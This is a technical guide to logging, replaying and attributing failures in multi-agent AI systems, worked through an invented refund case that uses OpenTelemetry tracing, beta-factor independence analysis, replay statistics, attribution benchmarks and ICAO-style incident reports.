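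The health check passes because it doesn't measure whether the component is doing its work. Nor did the telemetry measure the radios' work when the Mars orbiters' radios went quiet in 1971.

AI agents are especially prone to silent failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a conventional program may raise an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail without raising one and produce a wrong answer many steps later. A low error count is therefore weak evidence that an agent is working.

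A component that depends on the suspected one is a better source of evidence. The talk presents Panorama, a system that detects complex failures from observations already available inside large systems. In the refund system, the payment agent's program could fetch the original price directly from the database and refuse any larger refund. Each refusal would provide independent evidence about the orchestrator's work.

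### What the tracing standards cover

An operator can record all this in an existing format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that software produces about how it runs. It represents a trace as a set of *spans*, each describing one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation a call belongs to. It has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that answered, so an investigator could notice a substitution. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds fields for tool names, tool calls, errors and the amount of text processed.

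By default, however, these conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A default trace of the bad refund could show that each agent ran, which models answered and that no errors occurred, without containing either 90 or 900. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because large messages can be costly to store, sensitive data is subject to regulations, and access to it needs to be controlled.

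Recording content is easy to turn on. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that one line of code starts tracing calls to OpenAI's models from a Python program, though the developer must enable the capture of prompts and answers separately. The operator should also check that the software does not shorten long messages, because the conventions allow it to.

Following the conventions does not guarantee independent records of the two sides of a handover. For a call to a remote agent, they recommend a "client" span, which records the call from the caller's side. To record the remote agent's side, the operator also has to set up recording where that agent runs. If both agents run inside one program, the same process may write the records for both sides.

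The formats may still change. TrueFoundry (2026), which sells tools for running AI systems, reports that the AI conventions now have their own repository, where they were still marked as in development and had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

To match records from different components, investigators need an identifier that the components pass along with each request. *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines a short header to carry it. The header contains a 32-character identifier for the whole trace, a 16-character identifier for the individual request, a version number and a set of flags. The retrieval agent and the orchestrator can then attach the same trace identifier to their records even if they use tracing tools from different companies.

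The header identifies a request but does not contain the message or any evidence that the receiver read it correctly. It also does not guarantee that a record exists. One of its flags indicates that the caller may have recorded the request, but the standard treats the flag as a recommendation, and a busy receiver may record less.

Such decisions matter because many operators keep only a sample of their traces. If the three agents in the refund system each independently recorded one run in ten, only one run in a thousand would have records from all three. If the system made the choice once and every agent followed it, one run in ten would have a complete trace. That is still too few for refunds, because the payment looks successful at the time and the complaint may arrive days later. The company should keep the handover records for every refund until customers have had time to complain.

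### Whether two channels are independent

Two log files are not necessarily two independent channels. An operator can compare them on five points:

| What they might share | How one fault could affect both |
|---|---|
| Process | A crash stops both records at the same moment |
| Storage | A full disk or a deletion removes both |
| Credentials | An expired key blocks both, or a misbehaving agent can alter both |
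| Clock | Both have the same wrong time |
| Model | Both contain the same misreading |

The operator can check directly which records survive a failure by deliberately breaking a test copy of the system, for example by stopping the orchestrator halfway through a run, revoking its key or filling its disk. This can reveal that two logs shown as separate in a diagram both pass through the same program.

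Separate clocks create a difficulty of their own, because their times may not agree. For a message that gets a reply, the two sides can estimate the difference between their clocks. If the sender sends at t₁ and gets the reply at t₄ by its own clock, and the receiver gets the message at t₂ and replies at t₃ by its clock, the receiver's clock is ahead by about

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

Suppose the orchestrator sends a request at 0.0 seconds and gets the reply at 0.4, while the retrieval agent records receiving the request at 5.1 and replying at 5.3. The retrieval agent's clock is ((5.1 − 0.0) + (5.3 − 0.4)) / 2, or 5 seconds, ahead. This estimate assumes that the request and the reply took equally long to travel.

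A component's own account of its reasoning is not a second channel. If the retrieval agent misreads "90.0" and then explains that the customer paid $900, the explanation comes from the same model and repeats the same misreading. Asking the orchestrator afterwards what it received has the same weakness, since it may answer from its own mistaken summary. Such explanations can suggest where to look, but Chen and colleagues note that the snippets of agents' reasoning sometimes included in the Who&When logs do not replace a record of what was in each agent's prompt.

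The *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, helps show how much sharing matters. It divides a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every channel together, and β is the fraction in the second group. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common way to model common cause failures across industries.

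If each of two channels fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure. The second is the chance that both channels happen to fail separately.

Suppose each channel loses or corrupts its record in 1 per cent of runs. If the channels failed independently, both would fail in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of runs. If a tenth of each channel's failures came from a shared cause, both would fail in 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.11 per cent, of runs. That is about 11 times as often, and the shared cause would account for more than nine in ten of those double failures.

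| Share of failures in common (β) | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 30% | 0.30% |
| 100% | 1% |

Adding a third channel of the same kind would barely help, because the model assumes that a shared failure disables every channel. With β still at a tenth, all three would fail in about 0.10 per cent of runs. Keeping two channels and halving β would reduce the rate of total failure to 0.06 per cent. The operator would therefore do better to move one log to separate storage than to add a third log on the same disk.

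According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors, and an older checklist goes up to 30 per cent. Both rely heavily on judgement and neither was designed for language models, so these percentages should not be read as estimates for AI systems. Two copies of one model reading the same message could share most of their mistakes. Rausand and Lundteigen list the same software, staff, procedures and location among the things that make failures shared, and all of these apply to many AI systems.

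### Cost, privacy and data volume

If each of a refund's four handovers produces two one-kilobyte records, 1,000 refunds a day would produce only 8 megabytes of records.

Huo and colleagues note that the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The inputs add up to even more, because an agent often resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose a run makes 29 calls, about the average for Magentic-One in TraceElephant, and its input grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. Recording every input in full would mean storing nearly 1.5 million tokens, or roughly 6 megabytes at four bytes per token. A thousand such runs a day would produce 6 gigabytes.

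Most of this is repetition, so the total falls to about 0.4 gigabytes a day if the system stores each message once and later records point to the stored copy. The record must still show which messages went into each prompt and in what order.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. Chen and colleagues avoided most of it by using public test tasks and a web browser with no personal history. They also filtered out file paths and possible personal details, and inspected each trace before release. A company with real customers cannot choose harmless data, and a second record is another place personal information can leak from. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the messages separately, with their own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

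Redaction can remove the evidence that the record is meant to preserve. If a privacy filter replaces every amount with "[amount]", all four combinations in the earlier table look the same. The refund company could instead remove names and card numbers but keep the order number and the amount.

Another option is to store a *keyed hash* of the message, a short code that a program computes from the text and a secret key. Matching codes show that the sender and receiver recorded the same message. If the hash used no key, anyone who saw the code could work out a refund amount by computing the code for every likely amount and comparing. Differing codes show that the message changed but not how, and "90" and "90.0" produce different codes even though they mean the same price.

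The operator also has to decide whether to keep issuing refunds when the recorder fails. If refunds stop, a logging fault interrupts the business, but if they continue, the company will have no evidence about the runs made during the failure. A reasonable compromise is to let small refunds through and hold large ones until the recorder works again.

### A minimum version for a small operator

A small company may run all its agents in one program and have nobody to maintain a tracing system. It can still get most of the benefit for a simple task like refunds:

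1. Give each refund a run identifier, and put it in the database query and in the reference field of the payment.
2. Save the exact messages that go into and out of each agent, with the time and the model and prompt versions.
3. Copy these records to storage where the agents' credentials can add entries but cannot change or delete them.
4. Keep the database's query log and the payment company's statement. Separate systems already produce them, so they are nearly free second channels.
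5. Have ordinary code compare each refund with the original price before any money moves.
6. Run the known-answer tests every day and after any change to a model or prompt.

In the refund case, the database log would show 90.0, the payment statement would show $900, and the saved messages would show where the amount changed. The handover between the retrieval agent and the orchestrator is the weak point, because one program records both sides of it. If the company can make only one improvement, it should run the retrieval agent as a separate process with its own log.

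## Investigating a failure in a multi-agent system

An investigator can rerun an AI system as often as the budget allows, changing one part between runs, to see whether the failure recurs. This was not possible with the Mars 3 landing. However, a rerun will not exactly repeat the original run, because language models' answers vary and the models, tools and data may all have changed since the failure.

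Suppose the refund company did not record the messages between its agents. It knows that a customer who paid $90 received $900. It has the customer's request, the database's reply of "90.0", the prompts, the version numbers and the orchestrator's summary. A sensible investigation would go in this order:

1. Preserve the records and versions.
2. Find the latest evidence that each component worked.
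3. Test each component alone.
4. Replay the run unchanged.
5. Substitute one part at a time.
6. Test combinations of parts.

### Preserving the evidence

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because some of it will soon disappear. Logs expire, and an engineer may fix a prompt before anyone has saved the faulty version. Once the refund goes through, the order's status in the database also changes to "refunded", so the same query returns a different reply the next day.

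In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built SymTrace, a logging system that keeps a full set of records. It saves the task, the starting state, the configuration, and every request to a model or tool with its reply. It also saves which events depended on which, and the order they happened in. The order needs its own record because agents may work in parallel, and the dependencies alone would allow several orders.

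The investigator then looks for the latest evidence that each component worked. Suppose the bad refund went out on Tuesday at 11:00. The retrieval agent had passed its known-answer test at 09:00, and the payment agent had paid another customer correctly at 10:50. The orchestrator's last correct refund was on Monday morning, and someone edited its prompt that afternoon. The edit could have caused the bad refund, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

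An earlier success counts as evidence only if the input was similar to the one that failed, so a correct refund of "45.00" is not enough. If nothing changed before the failure, the fault may have been there all along, and an unusual input may have triggered it.

### Testing each component alone

The company's regular known-answer tests use a fake order, but after an incident each component should get the exact input from the failed run, including any earlier conversation in its prompt. An agent that reads "90.0" correctly in a short test message may misread it at the end of a long one.

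A component that fails when tested alone may have done no harm in the real run, because a later component corrected its mistake. As with the known-answer tests, passing doesn't rule a component out, because it may still fail in the full system. Testing components alone takes little effort and helps investigators choose which ones to pursue, but they have to run the whole system again to learn which ones contributed to the failure.

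### Replaying the run

The first replays should again swap the payment agent for a dummy and change nothing else, to measure how often the original set-up fails. In the invented case, the investigator feeds in the recorded request and database reply 20 times, and the system approves a wrong refund 8 times.

One replay would have shown very little. If the system fails 40 per cent of the time, it passes a single replay 60 per cent of the time without any repair. A repair that cut the failure rate to 5 per cent would raise that to 95 per cent, so a single pass is only about 1.6 times as likely (0.95 / 0.60) with the repair as without it. An unchanged system would still pass five replays in a row about 8 per cent of the time, and six in a row about 5 per cent.

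Real systems vary at least this much. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks and reran each one three times. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but only 68 per cent of the complete reruns produced the same failure. All three reruns did so in only 41 per cent of cases. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

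SymTrace restarts the system and answers each request with the recorded reply until it reaches the suspected step. From there the models and tools run live. If a request differs from the recorded one, the replay stops. Reusing recorded replies raised the share of replays that reproduced the failure to 81 per cent. The gain over a complete rerun was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps, and about 26 when it could reuse nine or more.

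The remaining variation came partly from the model and partly from outside it. In one case, three replays with identical histories gave three different unsupported answers. In one original run, Wikipedia's interface replied normally, but in the replay it returned a "too many requests" error.

Recorded replies cover only the queries made in the original run. If a corrected message leads the orchestrator to make a new database query, the investigator can only run it against the database as it is now. The original model may also be unavailable, because a provider can withdraw a model or update it without changing its name. The investigator is then testing a successor, which is closer to testing another spacecraft of the same design than to flying the lost one again. Saving the version number helps only if somebody still runs that version.

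### Substituting one part at a time

The investigator next replaces the retrieval agent's output with the correct record and changes nothing else. The system now fails in 1 of 20 replays.

| Retrieval agent's output | Wrong refund | Correct refund |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, run live | 8 | 12 |
| Replaced by the correct record | 1 | 19 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference this large arising by chance. There were 9 failures in 40 replays. If the replacement had no effect, those failures would have fallen at random between the two groups, and the probability of exactly 8 among the original 20 would be

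C(20,8) × C(20,1) / C(40,9) ≈ 0.0092

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the more extreme split of 9 and 0 gives 0.0098. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p of about 0.02. With only five replays in each group, 2 failures against 0 would have given a p of 0.44, although the original set-up would have failed just as often.

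So the retrieval agent's output makes a real difference to whether the refund is wrong. Since the recorded database reply was correct, the fault probably lies in the agent or in the code around it. Several questions remain open:

- **The remaining failure.** One failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, so there may be a second fault.
- **The wording.** If the replacement was a tidy "$90.00" and the agent normally writes "90.0", the change may have hidden a fault in how the orchestrator reads numbers. A better test keeps the agent's own wording and corrects only the amount.
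- **The safeguard.** The orchestrator may have had the original order in front of it and could have noticed the mismatch. The replays do not show whether that was its job.
- **The day itself.** Replays show what the system tends to do, not what it did for this customer.

The replays can narrow down the last of these, because this time the investigator records every message. Suppose the retrieval agent sent $900 in seven of the eight failures, and in the other it sent $90 and the orchestrator changed the amount. If conditions were the same on the day of the real refund, the odds are about seven to one that the retrieval agent caused the error. A saved copy of the original message would have shown which component did.

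An investigator who tries many substitutions will eventually find one that seems to work. If ten substitutions that have no effect are each tested at a threshold of p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40 per cent if the tests are independent. Any substitution that seems to work therefore needs to be retested on a fresh set of replays.

A rerun can also produce the correct final answer without fixing the fault. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the agents could not extract the weather data. In a complete rerun, the agents still could not extract the data, but they gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, and acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

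### Testing combinations

Changing one part at a time can mislead when two parts interact. Suppose that a month later, after both agents have been updated, another customer who paid $90 receives $9. The old retrieval agent wrote prices as "$90.00", while the new one passes them on in the database's format, "90.0". The old orchestrator read either form correctly. The new one converts prices to cents by deleting the decimal point, so "$90.00" becomes 9,000 cents, but "90.0" becomes 900.

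| | Old orchestrator | New orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| **Old retrieval agent** | 0 of 20 fail | 0 of 20 fail |
| **New retrieval agent** | 0 of 20 fail | 20 of 20 fail |

Restoring either the old retrieval agent or the old orchestrator in the new system makes the failure disappear. An investigator who tries only one of these changes will blame the new version of that component, with equally good evidence in either case. Only the full table shows that the fault is in the pairing of the new retrieval agent with the new orchestrator.

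The opposite mistake is also possible. If two components each have a fault that is enough on its own to make the refund go wrong, replacing either one leaves the failure in place, so neither seems to be the cause. The failure stops only when the investigator replaces both.

Testing every combination soon requires many runs. Three components with two versions each have 8 combinations, and ten have 1,024. It makes sense to start with pairs of components that exchange messages directly and have both changed recently.

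### What counts as the decisive step

Even perfect replays would not settle every dispute, because "which step caused the failure?" has more than one meaning.

The best-known definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, step t contained a *decisive error*. When there are several, the earliest is the decisive step:

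t* = min { t : the run fails as recorded, and succeeds with step t corrected }

The formal version adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". This is a generous assumption, since a real system might make a new mistake after the correction. A replay tests the harder question of whether the system as it stands would have recovered.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for the first unrecoverable failure. In one example from the 2025 study's data, the annotators had blamed a step that was not fatal, because the orchestrator recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

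Consider a system that writes market reports. At step 3 a search agent cannot find a sales figure and invents one. At step 6 a checker, whose job is to compare figures with their sources, approves it. The report goes out with the false figure. Suppose an investigator runs three sets of 20 replays:

| What the replay keeps from the failed run | Correct reports |
|---|---|
| Neither mistake: the real figure replaces the invented one | 18 of 20 |
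| The invented figure, with the checker run afresh | 12 of 20 |
| The invented figure and the approval | 0 of 20 |

If the decisive step is the earliest error whose correction reverses the failure, it is step 3. If it is the point at which recovery became impossible, it is step 6, because until then the checker still had a good chance of catching the invention. Barke and colleagues' working rule, the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover", could also point to step 3, since this run never recovered from it. An investigator should state whether the test is that the agent did not recover or that it could not have recovered.

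Knowing whether the search agent or the checker made the decisive error is not enough to prevent a repeat. If the search agent invents a figure in 10 per cent of runs and the checker misses 40 per cent of inventions, 4 per cent of reports will contain an invented figure. Halving either rate reduces this to 2 per cent. The cheaper repair is therefore better, but no definition of the decisive step includes cost.

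Inventions should still be taken especially seriously. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with omissions. If a search agent reports that it found nothing, a later agent can see the gap and search again. Later agents have no obvious reason to do so when the search agent has invented a figure.

### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several valid attributions for one failure. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step that they thought had helped cause the failure. They also wrote down why, and what the agent should have done instead. All three agreed on only 16 per cent of the marked steps, two agreed on 28 per cent, and only one expert marked the other 56 per cent.

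The experts disagree partly because they have different ideas of a good plan. An expert who thinks the system should have searched the web first will mark the step where it started writing code, while another sees nothing wrong until the code fails. MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

The benchmark may make agreement look harder than it is, because In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which point of view to take. Barke and colleagues gave three annotators shared definitions and guidelines for 30 runs, and the average Cohen's kappa between pairs was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The runs and tasks differed, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the effect of guidance, but it does suggest that choosing a definition first removes some of the disagreement.

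Disagreement also means that an automated method can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 cases from the 2025 study and found the official answer uncertain in 14. In seven of these they could find no clear error at the official step. GPT-5 matched the official step in 7 per cent of the uncertain cases, compared with 53 per cent of the other 15.

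### How well automated attribution works

Reading a long trace takes a person 20 minutes or more, so researchers have tried to get models to do it. This work started with Who&When, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues published with their definition. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling its 184 failures, which came from 127 systems. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best for finding the exact step was right in 14.2 per cent. Models were better at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, but usually better at finding the step when they read the log step by step. On logs of more than about 90 steps, the accuracy of all the methods was close to zero.

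Newer models do much better with only a prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on Who&When. The best identified the correct agent in 67 per cent of short runs and 82 per cent of long ones, and the correct step in 52 per cent of short runs and 39 per cent of long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, in which case one long run changes a score by more than three percentage points.

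Other researchers have added machinery around the model, or replaced it:

- **Trained tracers** learn from failures with known answers. AgenTracer learned from replays with corrected steps and from faults that its developers planted. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, train a network on two graphs, one of the steps and one of the agents, so that it judges each step partly by who took it. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, use a simpler method that compares the words and characters in each step with those in the other steps of the same run.
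- **Repeated runs** can mean asking the judge several times or running the failed task several times. In and colleagues found that ten readings by one model usually gave a better ranking than three, and that mixing models from different companies helped more than repeating one.
- **Dependency graphs** show which steps relied on which. Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, asks a model to draw the graph. It keeps a link only if the earlier step seems both necessary and sufficient for the later one, and then searches along the links.
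- **Counterfactual checks** ask what would have happened if a step had been right. DCFA has a model imagine the outcome. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction and runs the system onwards from there.
- **Rule checks** look for broken constraints. AgentRx derives rules from the tools, the company's policy and the run so far. When a shop assistant agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, for example, it recounted them from the tool's reply.

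*Spectrum analysis*, a technique from software debugging, uses repeated runs of the task itself. It ranks each action by how much more often it appears in failed runs than in successful ones. One common score is

failed runs with the action / √(all failed runs × all runs with the action)

In the refund replays, "retrieval agent sends $900" appeared in 7 of the 8 failures and in none of the successes, so it scores 7 / √(8 × 7), or 0.94. "Orchestrator approves a refund" appeared in all 20 replays and scores 8 / √(8 × 20), or 0.63. The method needs no trained model, but it measures association, so an action that accompanies the fault without causing it would score just as highly.

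The table gives results for finding the exact step. Each row is a separate test with its own runs and labels, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Highest score | Others on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted: 52.4% | Opus 5, prompted: 50.8%; Qwen 7B, prompted: 12.7% |
| Who&When, long runs | Opus 4.8, prompted: 39.3% | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted: 35.7%; Qwen 7B, prompted: 0% |
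| ASCon's test of root faults | ASCon: 63.3% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted: 32.7%; AgenTracer: 22.4% |
| Who&When Pro, planted faults | RecordRoute: 88.5% | ASCon: 77.1% |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | RecordRoute: 27.1% | Qwen2.5-14B, prompted: 23.9%; ASCon: 18.8% |
| CatchBench, natural failures | RecordRoute: 37.5% | ASCon: 34.9%; Mixtral-8x7B, prompted: 19.8% |
| AgentRx's retail tasks | AgentRx with GPT-5: 42.7% | GPT-5 without the rule checks: 29.9% |

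RecordRoute scores far higher on planted faults than on natural ones. Part of the reason may be training data, since Duan and colleagues had 6,257 planted failures and only 218 from TraceElephant. Planted faults also carry signs of having been inserted. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by taking successful runs, inserting one error in each, and keeping only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels unusually trustworthy, because the inserted error demonstrably changed the outcome, but it also gives a tracer something to recognise other than the error.

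In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), a simple classifier found the step with the planted error in 95 per cent of runs from one agent system and 100 per cent from another, even though it read one step's reasoning at a time and could not compare it with anything else in the run. In the second system, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the planted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. A company that trains a tracer on planted faults should therefore test it on real failures before relying on it.

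The counterfactual methods have a different weakness. DCFA improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27 per cent over earlier methods, but it relies on a model's predictions of what would have happened. DoVer actually reruns the system after an edit, which turned 18 to 28 per cent of Magentic-One's failed attempts into successes, and 49 per cent of another system's failed attempts at mathematics problems. It confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of its hypotheses about what caused the failures, leaving 40 to 70 per cent undecided. Reruns sometimes succeed by luck, so one success after an edit is only weak confirmation of a hypothesis.

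Luan and colleagues provide a useful control for luck. They used a model and a set of rules to flag suspicious steps, then replayed each run up to the flagged step and added a repair instruction. One such attempt repaired 20 per cent of their failures, compared with 4 per cent for one intervention at a random step and 7 per cent for up to three complete reruns. Identifying suspicious steps evidently helped, though the repair instruction may explain part of the improvement.

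At these accuracies, an automated method can help an engineer decide what to read first. The cheaper form of AgentRx costs about $0.18 a run. RecordRoute's top three suggestions on CatchBench included the labelled step 78 per cent of the time, so an engineer could start with three steps instead of the whole trace. Totals over many failures may also be more reliable than verdicts on single failures. On Who&When's long runs, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, although they did poorly on individual cases.

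### When no single component is at fault

All these methods try to find the component at fault, but some failures may not have one. The most-cited evidence is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts failures into 14 types. Huo and colleagues report that it draws on more than 1,600 traces, and that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws do as much harm as individual models' errors.

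MAST makes a good case for examining the connections between agents as well as the agents. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have traced these failures to a component, because it labels whole runs without identifying the faulty step. A run labeled "coordination" may still contain one agent that ignored a clear instruction.

In one case Ma and colleagues examined, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. Both made a mistake, and blaming only one would leave the other's mistake uncorrected. Ma and colleagues found similar ambiguity about which agent was at fault in 5 of the 29 cases they re-examined, which was common enough to need its own category.

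When two components contribute to a failure, changing only one of them may be enough to fix it. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each make the same failed run succeed, and the $9 refund would stop if the company changed either agent. The investigator can recommend the easier change without blaming the component it affects.

DCFA has a rule for cases where no single correction is enough. It names the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That guarantees an answer, but the answer hides the other contributors. It is better to record the interaction itself:

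| Item | Entry for the $9 refund |
|---|---|
| Components and versions | New retrieval agent with new orchestrator |
| Exact message between them | "90.0" |
| What the sender meant | A price in dollars, as the database stores it |
| What the receiver assumed | A price with two digits after the point |
| Evidence that both are involved | 20 of 20 replays fail with both new versions, and none with either old version |
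| Missing rule | No agreed format for amounts of money |
| Possible repairs | Restore the old format, or make the orchestrator reject amounts without two decimal places |
| Person responsible for the rule | A named engineer |

An investigator should use this form only after testing the combinations, or "interaction fault" will become a label for any unexplained failure. The last entry matters because each agent may have its own team, with neither team responsible for the format of the message between them. The company should also add the pair to its daily known-answer tests, since each agent would pass if tested alone.

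## Writing an incident report that separates the components

The investigation of the $900 refund ended with odds of about seven to one that the retrieval agent had caused the error. If the company writes only "the retrieval agent misread the price" in its incident report, a later reader won't know those odds, that the conclusion rested on eight failed replays, or that nobody had kept the original message.

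Air accident investigators use a format that preserves this kind of information. It comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, explains how to use it in a manual for investigators.

### Keeping the facts apart from the analysis

ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) divides the main body of a final report into factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The factual part describes what happened without interpreting it. The analysis interprets those facts but can't introduce new ones. The conclusions must be exactly as certain as the analysis, so an event described as "likely" in the analysis must also be described as "likely" in the conclusions.

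Separating facts from analysis is useful because inferences are easily mistaken for facts. Nobody recorded what the retrieval agent returned, so "The retrieval agent returned $900" is an inference, even though it reads like an observation. If new evidence shows that the retrieval agent was not at fault, the company can rewrite the analysis and leave the facts as they are. A reader who disagrees with the analysis can also start again from the same facts.

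The separation is never complete, because investigators need some theory of the failure to decide which facts are relevant. Someone who never suspected the payment agent might not mention when it last worked. One safeguard is to give every component its own entry, even if nobody suspects it.

ICAO also asks investigators to explain why they rejected a hypothesis, to label opinions as opinions and to deal openly with contradictory evidence. If they examined a possible factor in detail and ruled it out, that belongs in the findings too, because the next investigator may otherwise spend time ruling it out again.

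### The form, filled in for the $900 refund

The form below has six parts: events, components, channels, remaining explanations, the observation that would distinguish between them, and the location of the raw records. The entries describe the evidence after the replays. Suppose also that both agents and the orchestrator use a language model from an outside supplier, and that the supplier keeps a copy of every request for 30 days.

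The events come first, without any interpretation:

- On Monday afternoon, an engineer edited the orchestrator's prompt.
- At 11:00 on Tuesday, the database returned "90.0" for an order on which the customer had paid $90.
- The payment company then sent the customer $900.
- The orchestrator wrote: "Order found. Refund of $900 approved and paid."
- In later tests with a dummy payment agent, 8 of 20 replays approved a wrong refund. The retrieval agent sent $900 in seven of these, and the orchestrator changed the amount in the other.
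- When the investigator replaced the retrieval agent's output with the correct record, 1 of 20 replays failed.

The next part has a row for each component:

| Component | Last known good state | Evidence for a fault | Evidence against | Who supplied the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | This order, Tuesday 11:00 | None | Its log shows the correct price | Database team |
| Retrieval agent | Known-answer test, Tuesday 09:00 | Sent $900 in 7 of 20 replays | Passed the 09:00 test | Agent team |
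| Orchestrator | Correct refund, Monday morning | Changed the amount in one replay, and its prompt was new | 19 of 20 refunds were right when it had the correct record | Agent team |
| Payment agent | Another customer's refund, Tuesday 10:50 | None, but the replays did not test it | Paid the 10:50 refund correctly | Payment company |

The retrieval agent's pass at 09:00 is weak evidence because the fault is intermittent and the agent was tested only once. The last column shows that most of the evidence about the two main suspected components came from the team that built them, which also weakens it.

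The channels need a table of their own, including any that recorded nothing:

| Channel | What it could have revealed | What it shared with others | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query log | The price sent to the retrieval agent | Nothing with the agents | "90.0" |
| Orchestrator's summary | The amount the orchestrator approved | Comes from a suspect | $900 |
| Payment company's statement | The amount paid | Nothing with the agents | $900 |
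| Log of messages between agents | Where the amount changed | Would have run in the same program as the agents | Nothing, because nobody set it up |
| Model supplier's request log | The text each agent received | Belongs to the company whose model all the suspects use | Not yet requested |

This table stops a reader from counting the summary and the payment statement as two independent confirmations that the orchestrator approved $900. The orchestrator may have approved $90 and then copied the $900 figure into its summary from the payment agent's report.

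That possibility keeps the payment agent among the remaining explanations:

| Explanation | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieval agent sent $900 | 83% | Seven of the eight failed replays |
| The orchestrator changed $90 to $900 | 12% | One of the eight |
| The payment agent changed $90 to $900 | 5% | Investigator's judgement, without a test |

The investigator set aside 5 per cent for the payment agent and divided the other 95 in the ratio of seven to one. With only eight failures, the retrieval agent's true share of them could be anywhere from about 47 per cent to nearly 100, so the report needs to give the basis for the percentage next to it.

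The finding is "undetermined between the retrieval agent, the orchestrator and the payment agent, with the retrieval agent most likely".

The company could use the supplier's log to decide between them. If the request to the orchestrator's model contained $900, the error happened before the orchestrator acted. If that request contained $90 and the one to the payment agent contained $900, the orchestrator changed the amount. If both contained $90, the payment agent changed it. The company has to ask for the log before the 30 days are up, so the form should include the date.

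The last part lists where the raw records are, who is responsible for them and when they will expire. It should also include a hash of each file, so a later reader can check that the file hasn't changed. The original Mars 3 recordings are missing, and a note of who held them would at least have given researchers a place to start looking.

### Why "undetermined" must be an allowed finding

Many incident forms have a single box for the cause. An investigator who can't tell which of two components failed will probably enter the one that fails more often, and this distorts the company's records.

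Suppose a company has had 100 failures. The evidence clearly points to the retrieval agent in 40 and to the orchestrator in 20, but doesn't show which of the two failed in the other 40. If investigators have to name one component each time, and always pick the one with more clear failures, the records will show 80 failures for the retrieval agent and 20 for the orchestrator. The ratio will have gone from 2:1 to 4:1 without any new evidence. The next investigator may then use that ratio as a prior and be even quicker to blame the retrieval agent.

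ICAO states in its manual that when the evidence is insufficient, "there should be no hesitation in stating that the causes remain undetermined". It also treats ambiguity between two candidates as a finding, and gives the example of an investigation that could not establish whether the pilot-in-command or the co-pilot was flying.

Under the same passage, investigators may give the most likely scenario, with a word such as "probable", but not a list of possible causes. This restriction applies to the statement of causes. Under the manual, the analysis should discuss hypotheses and test them against the evidence, so the table of remaining explanations above belongs there. The table is also much narrower than a list of everything that might have gone wrong, because it covers a single ambiguity group.

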